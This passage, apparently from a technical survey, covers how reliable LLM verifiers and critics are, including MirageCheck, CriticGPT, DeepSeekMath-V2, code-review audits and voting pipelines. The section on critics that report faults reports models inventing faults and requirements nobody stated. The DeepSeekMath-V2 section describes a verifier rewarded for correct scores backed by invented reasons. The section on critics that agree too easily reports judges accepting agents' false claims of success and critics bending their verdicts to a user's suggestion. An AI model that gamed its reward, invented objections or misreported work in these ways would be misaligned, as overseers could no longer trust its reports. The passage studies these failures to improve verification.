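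They also varied parts of the training:

- **Training the checker as well as the solver.** With biomedical data, accuracy on questions that combine several documents rose from 19.3% to 29.2% when only the solver's answers counted in training, and to 35.7% when the checker's did too. The effect on hallucination was less consistent. With general data, the FACTS Grounding score was 80.1% for solver-only training and 76.6% for joint training.
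- **Penalising any mismatch.** With joint training on general data, the all-or-nothing penalty gave an average of 61.3% over seven tests, against 55.5% for a penalty in proportion to the number of mismatches.

All these variants hide the draft from the checker, so they can't show how much the hiding contributes. The checker also reads the same documents as the solver. If both misread a table in the same way, their answers match and the response isn't penalized.

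How often that happens depends on the task, but Jin and colleagues' models repeated their mistakes most of the time. When a model solved a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, its new answer matched or was compatible with the old one in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, solving again produced the right answer only 8.3% of the time. Seeing the earlier answer was therefore only part of the problem, since the models usually misread the image again without it.

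### Looking for one observation that could refute the answer

If a model's second attempt does produce a different answer, the disagreement can show the checker where to look. This is the idea behind MirageCheck, the method that Jin and colleagues developed in response to their findings. It rechecks only answers that an ordinary self-check has accepted, and the same model performs every step in a fresh session:

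1. The model answers the question again without seeing the proposed answer, which produces a rival.
2. In the step called Contrast, it reads both answers, without the image, and writes a neutral question about what the image would have to show to tell them apart.
3. In Measure, it sees the image and that question, but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In Bind, it receives the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that the observation supports. It isn't told which was the original.

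The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it. If the original answer places a shadow in the left lung and the rival places it in the right, the question might be "On which side of the chest is the shadow?" The rival answer only helps to choose the question and doesn't count as a vote.

| Method | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-check | 71% | 19% |
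| Solve again and compare | 90% | 6% |
| Describe the image, then judge the answer | 59% | 26% |
| MirageCheck | 45% | 36% |

These are averages over the six models and five datasets, with false rejection calculated from the published scores. In another set of averages in the same paper, MirageCheck's false acceptance is 39.5%. Solving the problem again and comparing the answers caught fewer errors than the ordinary check, because a repeated mistake counts as confirmation.

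MirageCheck accepts fewer wrong answers than the ordinary check, but it also rejects nearly twice as many right ones. In the example with 412 right answers in 1,000, it would reject 154 of the 417 wrong answers that the ordinary check accepted, along with 70 of the 335 right ones. About half of the answers it accepted would still be wrong.

However, MirageCheck does more than reject answers at random. On one dataset, it raised balanced accuracy, which weighs both kinds of error equally, from 56.4% to 64.2%, while revoking the same number of acceptances at random lowered it to 55.3%. On the hardest dataset, which tests expert medical reasoning, MirageCheck scored 51.8%, slightly below the ordinary check and close to the 50% expected from guessing.

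MirageCheck made about nine model calls per answer, so the researchers also compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. The vote accepted 76% of the wrong answers, and MirageCheck accepted 56%. This comparison covers only the cases in which every method gave a usable verdict, which were fewer than half of those sampled.

In the most practical test, a model answered, read the checker's verdict and explanation, and answered again, for up to five rounds. With ordinary self-checks, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck, it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the decline but didn't noticeably improve the answers.

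### What a new family, a fresh context and new evidence each add

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared review by other models with review by a fresh session of the original model. The fresh session found 48% of the factual errors. The six setups with other models found between 35% and 58%, so at least one did worse than the fresh session. A developer who has only a weaker model from another family may be better off using a fresh session of the original model.

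The different model also raised more false alarms on code. About 36% of the faults it reported were real, compared with 47% for the fresh session. It found only slightly more of the actual errors (40% against 37%). At those rates, for every 100 real errors, the different model would raise about 72 false alarms and the fresh session about 42. Whether finding three more errors justifies 30 more false alarms depends on who has to read the reports.

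MirageCheck suggests that isolation helps on its own, but much less than asking a question that could separate the two answers. On one dataset, letting the model see both answers while it examined the image raised false acceptance by 3 percentage points. Removing the Contrast step, which decides what to look for, raised it from 53% to 72%.

*VeriHarness* (2026), which concerns agents working on long tasks, describes similar reasons why a model can usefully check itself. When several attempts at a task disagree, they may show which specific value is in doubt. The checker can then focus on that value, by looking up a source or redoing a calculation. It can also follow a checklist based on past failures, which may include a requirement that every attempt missed. The checker can be the same model as the generator, but it has to do something the generator didn't.

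New evidence helps a checker only if it settles the point in dispute. Jin and colleagues tested this with 40 medical images, each with a box marking a region. Five models judged claims such as "the centre of the box is in the left half of the image". They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, and in 44% when given the box's true vertical position, which is irrelevant to left and right. When they were given the horizontal position, the figure rose to only 57%, even though that position settles the question.

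## Critics that report faults that are not there

The models in the medical-image test often gave wrong verdicts even when they had the deciding evidence. A critic that wrongly rejects an answer usually has to give a reason, so in effect it hallucinates a fault. If it says that the second sentence of the paragraph on shift work misreports a finding, someone has to look up the finding to learn that the sentence was right.

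### Longer lists of complaints

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Training made CriticGPT more likely to write the kind of critique that contractors ranked highly.

The contractors also noted whether each critique found the inserted bug and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks (complaints too trivial to matter). CriticGPT found far more of the inserted bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. It also reported more invented bugs and nitpicks than they did.

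The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to catch a given bug. Suppose a critic lists its complaints in order of confidence, and the first has a 60% chance of being real, the second 30%, the third 15% and the fourth 5%:

| Complaints reported | Real faults found, on average | Invented faults, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 2.90 |

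When a critic reports more faults, most of the additional ones are not real. A test that counts only the real faults found therefore favours critics that report more, even if most of their complaints are false.

On a correct answer, every complaint is wrong. If a critic examines *k* separate points, has a probability *q* of inventing a fault at each one, and rejects the answer after any complaint, its false rejection rate is:

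false rejection = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

If the mistakes are independent and *q* is 5%, the critic wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers that contain one point, 19% of those with four and 40% of those with ten. Even a low rate of false alarms therefore leads the critic to reject many of the longer correct answers.

McAleese and colleagues built a control for this trade-off. CriticGPT quotes a passage of code and then comments on it, so a program can make it continue by starting another quotation. The program collects 28 candidate critiques for each answer and picks the one with the highest total:

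total = predicted quality + length weight × number of quoted passages

Predicted quality comes from a model that imitates the contractors' rankings. The researchers tried four length weights, which gave critiques with about two, three, four and five comments on average. Higher weights gave more comprehensive critiques with more false complaints. The researchers couldn't say which weight was best for training, because they would have had to repeat the whole process at each one to find out.

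People could improve on the trade-off by editing CriticGPT's comments. Contractors who started from these comments often deleted some. Their edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than critiques by people working alone.

OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second reviewers without a critique gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT's reports were therefore informative, but about three in four described problems that were invented, minor or unconvincing to the person checking them.

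### Rewarding the right score for the wrong reason

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the job of checking complaints to another model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a verifier reads a mathematical proof, lists any faults and gives the proof a score. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scores 0. Mathematicians had scored a set of proofs in the same way, and training rewarded the verifier for matching them:

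reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

The full formula also required the right output format, but it did not depend on whether the reported faults existed. Suppose the fifth step of a proof divides by zero, and the experts scored the proof 0. A verifier that scores it 0 because of an imaginary error in the second step earns the same full reward as one that finds the division by zero.

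This loophole applies only to flawed proofs. If a verifier invents a fault in a correct proof and lowers the score to 0.5, its reward also drops to 0.5. The formula therefore doesn't encourage rejecting correct proofs, but it lets a verifier score a flawed proof correctly while citing invented faults, which don't help a generator repair the proof.

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in three steps:

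1. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score.
2. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to give these grades itself.
3. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis with the right score but a grade of 0 now earned nothing.

On proofs held back from training, the average grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. A test of verdicts alone would therefore have missed both the problem and the improvement. The size of the improvement is less certain because the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the grades, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier grades highly. Shao and colleagues don't report how many invented faults mathematicians found before and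 after the change.

Their results on competition problems give some indirect evidence. For each hard problem, the finished system revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the system ran out of attempts. If each check had an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting a fault in a correct proof, only about 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. At 1%, about 53% would. The proofs that mathematicians accepted as complete solutions, including those for five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, passed all 64. The checks must therefore have wrongly reported faults in these proofs very rarely. But the system had revised the proofs to satisfy its own checks, so the rate for correct proofs from other sources could be higher.

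### Code review with a faulty answer key

Measuring a false rejection rate requires knowing which answers are correct. In March 2026, Jin and Chen reported in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that language models rejected many correct programs. They showed five models a written requirement and a short Python function, and asked whether the function met the requirement. Each requirement had two functions, one supposedly correct and one with a bug. The first of three prompts asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected version.

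On HumanEval, one of the three sets of programming problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct functions with the first prompt, 58.5% with the second and 73.2% with the third. Averaged over all models and problem sets, the false rejection rate rose from 41.9% with the first prompt to 60.7% with the third, while the false acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 7.9%.

The extra strictness did not make accepted programs more likely to be correct, because that depends on the ratio between the acceptance rates for correct and buggy programs. With the first prompt, the models accepted 58.1% of the correct programs and 11.5% of the buggy ones. With the third, they accepted 39.3% and 7.9%. The ratio was about 5 in both cases. A pipeline using the third prompt would have rejected 19 more of every 100 correct programs, with the same verifier gain.

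Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 false rejections by reason. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an example. In another 14.1%, it added a requirement that nobody had stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and audited the answer key. The code for checking MBPP, the largest problem set, defined the tests but never ran them, so every function that loaded counted as passing, including 252 buggy ones. MBPP's 533 pairs of functions also covered only 91 different requirements, so one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. In HumanEval, 17 functions labeled correct failed stronger tests, as did 8 in MBPP, and those 8 appeared 46 times among the pairs.

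The averages in the first row below are Farrag's calculation from Jin and Chen's results:

| Reviewers and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, audited labels | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, after examining disputed programs | 3.7% | 5.9% |

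Most of the drop from the first row to the third came before the audit. With the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as many supposedly correct programs as the older ones had. Better models are a plausible reason, but the settings and system prompt also changed. The audited set also adds Java programs and counts each program once, so the change from the second row to the third can't be attributed to better labels alone.

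For the last row, Farrag re-examined all 135 programs that had passed the audit as correct but that at least one model had rejected when given the longest prompt. Heooked for valid inputs on which these programs failed. This and related checks found 79 defective programs that had passed the audit. Of these, 39 were first found through the rejected programs, and in 29 of those 39, a model that rejected the program had already named the real defect.

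Sometimes the requirement was wrong. One MBPP task asks for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input, and its example gives 4 for an input of 5, but 4 factorial is 24, which is not divisible by 5. The "correct" program also fails for an input of 7, so a critic that rightly rejected it would be marked wrong. For the same reason, some of the "logic errors" classed as baseless in the original study may have been real. The final rates in the table may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in rejected programs, and faulty programs that every model accepted still count as correct.

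The longer prompt still increased false rejections after these checks, though by far fewer percentage points. With the audited labels, asking for an explanation and a fix raised the false rejection rate for all six models, by 2.6 to 8.3 percentage points. The relative increase was 1.37 to 1.51 times, depending on the scoring, close to the 1.45 times in the original study. After the disputed programs were resolved, the average increase was 2.2 points.

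The longer prompt raises more false alarms, but it also gives developers explanations and proposed fixes. When models correctly rejected a buggy program, their fix passed the tests 93.1% of the time, and other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations had identified the planted bug. Farrag estimates that in 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, either prompt would catch about 9.9 of the bugs, but the short prompt would also reject 3.3 correct programs and the long one 5.3. About a third of the long prompt's alarms would therefore be false, even with these low error rates. In a pipeline that uses only the verdict, the longer prompt adds false alarms without catching noticeably more bugs.

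### Reading more without judging better

Giving a critic more material to review at once can have a similar effect. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) tested models that check an agent's planned actions, such as refunds and order changes, before the agent carries them out. They paired each faulty plan with a correct one that differed in a single action. Each checker's score was the share of faulty plans it rejected minus the share of correct plans it rejected, so a checker that rejects everything scores 0.

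When Llama 3.3 70B reviewed two shopping actions at a time, it rejected 79.5% of the faulty plans and 19.4% of the correct ones. Its score, the first rate minus the second, was about 60 points. When it reviewed eight at a time, it rejected 97.0% of the faulty plans and 93.5% of the correct ones, and the score fell below 4. All six models in the study did best with one or two actions.

Much of the problem was missing information. In a longer plan, most of the earlier steps haven't run yet, so the checker doesn't have their results. When Han and colleagues supplied those results, Llama's false rejection rate on eight-action plans fell from 93.5% to 29.0%. These rates are rough because the shopping test had only 31 correct plans, but the overall pattern was the same in a second test with 200.

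A critic of factual claims can make the same mistake. If it can't open a cited article, it may report the claim as unsupported when it simply hasn't seen the support. A critic that flags every article it doesn't recognise would catch Harland and Voss, but it would also flag real articles that few people have read.

### When harsh verdicts are right

A high rejection rate doesn't prove that a critic is inventing faults. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) had a small model attempt hard geometry problems 16 times each. They selected 195 problems for which at least one attempt gave the right number, and gave GPT-5.4 one such attempt per problem to check. The critic wasn't told the correct answer or that the solution had reached it. It judged 12 solutions sound, refuted 181 and was unsure about two.

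The critic rejected 93% of the solutions that had correct final answers. These rejections weren't necessarily mistakes, because the critic's task was to decide whether the reasoning followed from the given facts, and a solution can reach the right number through invalid steps. Many solutions assumed geometric relations that the problem didn't state, or applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. These are reasoning errors, although assuming an unstated relation is close to inventing a fact.

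People reviewed eight of the refutations and agreed with all eight, as well as with all 12 of the "sound" verdicts. Eight is a small sample. Even if the critic were wrong in 31% of its refutations, eight chosen at random would all be right about 5% of the time. Yue and Qu point out that about 12% of the refutations, or roughly 22, depend on details of the figure that the written description doesn't fully settle, and the critic may have been too strict there.

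The verdicts were also little help in choosing between answers, which can happen even when a critic is right about nearly every flaw. The critic read a solution with a wrong answer for each of the same problems and refuted all 195. The solution with the right answer got the better verdict on 16 problems and the worse one on two, and the other 177 were ties.

### Why critics object too much

Models may report faults that are not there in order to look independent, since a critic that always agrees seems useless. But simpler causes would produce the same complaints, and researchers have to rule those out first.

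Many critics object because they are instructed to. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a study of debate, uses a prompt that instructs each critic to point out any hallucinations or mistakes in another model's answer. The prompt deliberately leaves out whether the critic agrees, so that critics will lean towards finding faults, real or not. Hostile instructions also made models express less agreement in the opinion debates described earlier.

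Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested how much a prompt can change the number of errors a model reports. Six models looked for language errors in 123 short passages from learners' essays. One prompt said that a passage contained exactly two more errors than a human annotator had marked, and another said exactly two fewer. The stated counts therefore differed by 4, and the counts reported by the four GPT and Claude models differed by 3.28 to 3.74 on average. The two Gemini models' counts barely changed, but they were too low whatever the prompt said.

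In one passage with four marked errors, GPT-4o initially reported one error, which was real. When told there were six, it repeated that one and added five baseless complaints, including four about spaces that weren't in the text. It found none of the other three marked errors. Saying that a passage contained errors, without giving a number, had much less effect.

Rewards can also teach a critic to object. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a small critic on school mathematics problems, with a generator revising its answers in response to the critiques. One version of the reward gave the critic 1 point when a wrong answer became right, but only 0.2 when a right answer stayed right, and 0 when the final answer was wrong. The critic became what the researchers call "aggressive". It helped the generator correct more wrong answers but did not learn to preserve right ones.

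Two other rewards, based on whether the final answer was right and on how much it had improved, instead produced critics that recommended too few changes. Xi and colleagues got better results by first rewarding the critic for judging correctly whether an answer was right, and only then for helping the generator improve it.

Some false objections come from the critic's limited ability. Farrag also tested stronger versions of two reviewers. With the longest prompt, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the audited correct programs and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8%. Qwen 3.8 Flash rejected 18.4% and Qwen 3.7 Plus rejected 9.4%. The instructions were the same, so the differences must come from the models or, to some extent, from how the researchers ran them, but two pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

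Even strong models misread what a task requires. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that judges sometimes added conditions that the grading criteria didn't contain, such as particular wording. On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as required. *VerifierBench* (2026) similarly links many false rejections by model-written checking programs to requirements that the task doesn't justify.

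There is no direct evidence that critics object in order to look independent. A proper test would keep the answers, instructions and rewards the same and vary only whether the critic expects someone to judge its independence. If the critic invented more faults when it expected to be judged on this, that would support the explanation. None of these experiments makes that comparison, and no other experiment seems to either.

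The limited evidence fits obedience better than an attempt to look independent. In Yang's experiment, models also reported fewer errors when the prompt gave a low number. On a passage with four marked errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from reporting 11 errors to reporting two when the prompt said there were two. A model trying to look independent would have had little reason to lower its count to match. Yang can't tell whether the models were following an instruction or the number was biasing their judgment, but either way they moved towards what the user had said. Over-critique may often come from agreeing with the user's suggestion that something is wrong. Farrag mentions the same tendency as a possible reason why models edit correct code when asked to find and fix a bug.

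### Critics that agree too easily

In many tasks, the larger problem is that checkers accept faulty work. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed a task on a computer, using screenshots and the agent's own account of its work. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one across all the judges, and by about two to one among the strongest. These ratios compare numbers of mistakes rather than error rates, so they depend partly on how many tasks the agents had failed.

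In about two-thirds of all the errors, a judge accepted an unfinished task, and this was every judge's most common mistake. The judges relied much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failure when the agent ended by claiming success. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) calls the general pattern "agreeableness bias" and describes judges that accept most correct answers but catch few wrong ones.

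DeepSeek's researchers saw the same thing in mathematics before they trained their verifier. Models trained only to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws. When one model wrote a proof and graded it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found the flaws.

Farrag's reviewers had the opposite problem. They accepted only about 1% of buggy programs but rejected 3.7% to 16.0% of correct ones, depending on the prompt and the labels. The type of error probably explains much of the difference. A planted bug in a short function is on the page, and a model can find it by following the code. An unfinished computer task is mostly an omission, which is hard for critics to notice, and the agent may report that it finished the task. An invented citation is more like the unfinished task than the bug in this respect.

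Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, studied models that check mathematical solutions step by step. When Qwen3-8B wrongly rejected a step, it often presented a point of style as an error in reasoning. It also accepted faulty steps, often repeating the faulty calculation instead of redoing it. The researchers suspected the model was leaning towards a verdict before it wrote its reasons.

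To test this, they recorded the model's internal activity just before it discussed a faulty step. They took the average activity before correct rejections, subtracted the average before wrong acceptances, and added the difference back while the model was checking new solutions. This made the model stricter. One solution wrongly simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44. The unaltered model accepted this, but the stricter version calculated the correct answer, *x* + 59. A similar adjustment in the opposite direction made the model more lenient.

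When the same adjustment was applied to every solution, the stricter model caught more faulty steps but also rejected more correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues got better results by adding a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether a solution is correct, then makes the model stricter or more lenient to match. On one set of problems, a small Qwen model with this method scored 3.7 points higher than a vote over repeated checks and used a quarter of the computation. The score gives credit for both accepting correct solutions and locating errors.

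## Combining several verdicts into one decision

A developer can also make a pipeline stricter or more lenient without changing its checkers, by changing how many of them must approve an answer. With five checkers, the pipeline might require approval from all five or only from a majority. It might also have another model decide based on the verdicts, or send the objections back to the generator and check the revised answer.

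### Five checks under different rules

Suppose five checkers each have the error rates from the first section, 40% false acceptance and 10% false rejection, and an answer passes only if all five approve it. If they make their mistakes independently, a wrong answer passes with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A correct answer passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the pipeline rejects about 41% of correct answers. If all five make exactly the same mistakes, the rates stay at 40% and 10%.

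Real checkers fall in between. The last two columns of this table assume that the five checkers share a single verdict on 40% of answers and judge the rest independently. Any two of them then have an error correlation of 0.4, close to what Kohli and Chen measured between models.

| Approvals needed | Wrong answers accepted, independent | Correct answers rejected, independent | Wrong answers accepted, partly shared | Correct answers rejected, partly shared |
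|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 92% | under 0.1% | 71% | 4% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 32% | 1% | 35% | 5% |
| 4 of 5 | 9% | 8% | 21% | 9% |
| 5 of 5 | 1% | 41% | 17% | 29% |

Each checker accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects only 60% of wrong ones, so a majority vote removes most false rejections but few false acceptances. Requiring four approvals produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single checker, even when the checkers share some of their mistakes.

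When critics' mistakes overlap, requiring five approvals instead of four would stop about nine more false claims but reject nearly 160 more true ones in a set of 1,000 claims, 200 of them false. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for drug doses, but probably not for a literature review.

Rejecting an answer on any objection and requiring unanimous approval give the same result unless a checker returns no verdict. An answer with four approvals and one missing verdict passes the first rule because no checker objected, but fails the second because only four of the five approved.

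### Five passes for an olympiad proof

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, required five approvals from repeated runs of one verifier. Their pipeline wrote proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so it dealt with reasoning errors and not invented facts. It worked as follows:

1. The model writes a solution, then reviews it and tries to improve it.
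2. A verifier reads the solution step by step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the proof, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. Its prompt forbids it to repair anything.
3. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes complaints that turn out to be mistaken.
4. The model revises the solution. If it disagrees with a complaint, its instructions encourage it to rewrite the passage more clearly.
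5. The verifier checks the new version, and the cycle repeats. The pipeline accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

Requiring five passes reduces false acceptances, and reviewing each bug report reduces the false rejections that so many checks cause. Suppose the review deletes 80% of the complaints about correct answers and mistakenly deletes 10% of those about wrong ones. With the invented checker, each run's false rejection rate would fall from 10% to 2%, and its false acceptance rate would rise from 40% to 46%. If the runs were independent, requiring five passes would then reject about 10% of correct answers instead of 41%, and accept 2% of wrong ones instead of 1%.

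With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems. In a separate evaluation, in which each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected the one it rated best, scores ranged from 21.4% to 38.1%. The comparison doesn't show how much the five passes contributed, because the improvement in step 1 also gave the model a second allowance of reasoning. Huang and Yang noticed clear gains from that step before the verifier had read anything.

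They didn't measure the verifier's error rates, but they report from long use that it seldom missed a critical error, and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. It also flagged gaps that no mathematician would mind. If extra runs do catch missed errors, the runs are at least partly independent, but that depends on the task. On the medical images, a vote over repeated self-checks still let most errors through.

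### A missing verdict stored as a rejection

*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a unanimity rule that almost nothing could pass. The system searched for a proof of how large a share of a two-way exchange of bits an adversary can erase while the receiver still recovers the message. Earlier work had placed the answer to this open problem in coding theory between 3/5 and 2/3. No proof checker was available for the problem, so GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed every claimed solution, and all three had to approve it.

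Xu and colleagues ran the system three times, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. Twelve attempts reached the reviewers and received 36 reviews, but none was approved unanimously. Ten of those reviews contained no judgment of the mathematics, because the Claude reviewer returned no readable output eight times and hit a connection error twice. The program stored each failure as "not approved", just like a reasoned rejection.

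Approval was therefore impossible in 10 of the 12 events, however good the proof. The runs finished normally, and the records looked as if three reviewers had studied each proof and turned it down. Each safety measure was reasonable by itself, since a technical failure shouldn't let an unchecked proof through and unanimity is a cautious rule, but together they nearly always forced the verifier to reject.

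Even rare failures add up when every checker must approve an answer. If each of five checkers fails to return a readable verdict 2% of the time, the rule rejects about 10% of correct answers for that reason alone. The pipeline therefore needs to record these abstentions separately from approvals and rejections, so that it can retry the checker or alert an operator. Xu and colleagues suggest treating any result that includes an abstention as an error to report immediately.

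In three of the 12 events, Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. All three attempts claimed that the answer was exactly 2/3, and Gemini called one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". A pipeline that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. No other reviewer approved anything, so a majority rule would have blocked these attempts. Claude's verdict was missing from all but two events, so at least one of the three disagreements was a tie between Gemini and GPT.

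No expert examined the three attempts, so GPT's objections may have been wrong, although three correct solutions to an open problem would be surprising. Xu and colleagues also didn't compare the panel with repeated reviews by one model. A second review by Gemini might have found the same faults. Twelve events on one problem are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

### Corrections that lose their context

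The same system saved useful results, called lemmas, in a library that later attempts could search. A model extracted them from both the proof attempts and the reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added during the runs, 24 came from critiques of attempts that the panel had just rejected.

In one critique, the reviewer showed that an attempt's own equation gave 4/9, not the stated 5/8. The extractor saved this correction as a separate result. If a later attempt retrieved it, the correction would look like an established fact about the problem, with no sign that it was a rebuttal. Other lemmas extracted from critiques were true but useless.

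The extractor had instructions to save only what a text both stated and proved. That works for a proof, but a critique often states a claim only to show what would follow from it. For example, a critic in a research assistant with a memory might write that the catalogue contains no 2019 article by Harland and Voss on nurses' sleep. If the memory keeps the names, year and topic but loses the "no", the check will have caused the assistant to store an invented reference as a source.

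The 24 lemmas extracted from critiques are not necessarily false, and the other 69 also came from unverified attempts, since the panel never approved an attempt. The library did return lemmas from critiques to later attempts. Of its 1,469 answers, 174 cited at least one, and 21 of the 24 appeared at least once. Whether they did any harm is unknown, because finding out would require a comparison with a library that omits them. The simplest remedy is to stop extracting lemmas from critiques. Another is to label each statement with the attempt it was refuting and show that label whenever the library returns the statement.

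### Sending a rejected answer back for revision

Many pipelines request a new version after a rejection. This allows a correct answer to be accepted after a false rejection, but it also gives wrong answers several chances to pass. If three wrong attempts each have an independent 40% chance of acceptance, the pipeline accepts one of them 78% of the time. With the independent five-check rule, the chance of accepting one of ten wrong attempts would be about 10%.

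Revision can also make a correct answer wrong. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, counted the outcomes after each rejection. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote solutions to 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Flash-Lite itself, gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 8B each reviewed the same solutions, though Llama could solve almost none of the problems itself. After a rejection, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised its solution once.

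| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review found the most errors, but its six-point gain could be due to chance. The 12-point gain with gpt-oss-20B as the reviewer is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two final scores could be, so the firmest result is that self-review rejected 18 correct answers and gpt-oss-20B rejected one.

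Only three of those 18 false rejections led to a wrong final answer, because Flash-Lite returned the same answer in the other 15 cases. In one of the three, the reviewer used an irrelevant theorem to argue that 17 was too high, and Flash-Lite changed its correct 17 to 7. If it had changed all 18 correct answers to wrong ones, final accuracy would have been 43%, below the score without any review. A poor reviewer can therefore look harmless if the generator keeps its correct answers despite false rejections.

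Most rejections of wrong answers didn't lead to a repair either. After self-review rejected 41 wrong answers, Flash-Lite corrected 9, replaced 23 with different wrong answers and left 9 unchanged. After gpt-oss-20B rejected 27, Flash-Lite corrected 12, replaced 12 with different wrong answers and left 3 unchanged. Of all the answers Flash-Lite changed, whether originally right or wrong, 50% ended up correct with gpt-oss-20B's critiques and 26% with its own, but there were so few cases that the gap could be chance. The better reviewer clearly improved the choice of which answers to reject.

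A different reviewer would have been better for filtering than for revision. If the pipeline had withheld every rejected answer, self-review would have passed 34 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, so 83% of the passed answers would have been correct. Review by gpt-oss-20B would have passed 51 correct answers and 21 wrong ones, so 71% would have been correct. Self-review therefore has the higher verifier gain, at 31 points against 19, but it would have left 59 of the 100 questions unanswered.

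Tanveer attributes the differences to the reviewers' capability, but the evidence for that is weak. The study doesn't report how many of the problems gpt-oss-20B could solve, so that model may not be stronger than Flash-Lite. It also comes from another model family, and with only one such reviewer, the study can't separate the effect of family from that of ability. Llama's results show only that a very weak reviewer can double the cost without changing anything.

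The reviewers also saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, to stay within a provider's limits. Even so, 16% of gpt-oss-20B's reviews came back cut off, and the program counted them as acceptances. *VIVA LA VIDA* made the opposite choice, which hides failures just as well. The program accepted 16 answers without a usable review, and the records would have shown them as approved if Tanveer hadn't flagged them.

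Review by gpt-oss-20B also used about five times as many tokens as a single answer. A fair comparison would include a vote over five separate answers, which often performs as well as debate with the same amount of compute, but the study did not test this.

### Letting a model decide

A vote gives every verdict the same weight. If four critics judge the Harland and Voss citation from memory and a fifth searches a catalogue, the four can outvote the only one with evidence. A model that reads the critics' reasons before deciding could avoid this by giving the search more weight. It could also dismiss an objection that misquotes the text, which a rule that rejects on any objection cannot do.

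But a deciding model adds its own mistakes, and in the Elasky study it often seemed to accept the critic's opinion without checking it. Few studies compare a deciding model directly with voting. In one, *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents read a shared feed of material that could lead them to believe a false rumour. They accepted the rumour more than half the time under majority voting, and also when a judge decided, even though the judge could read the original material.

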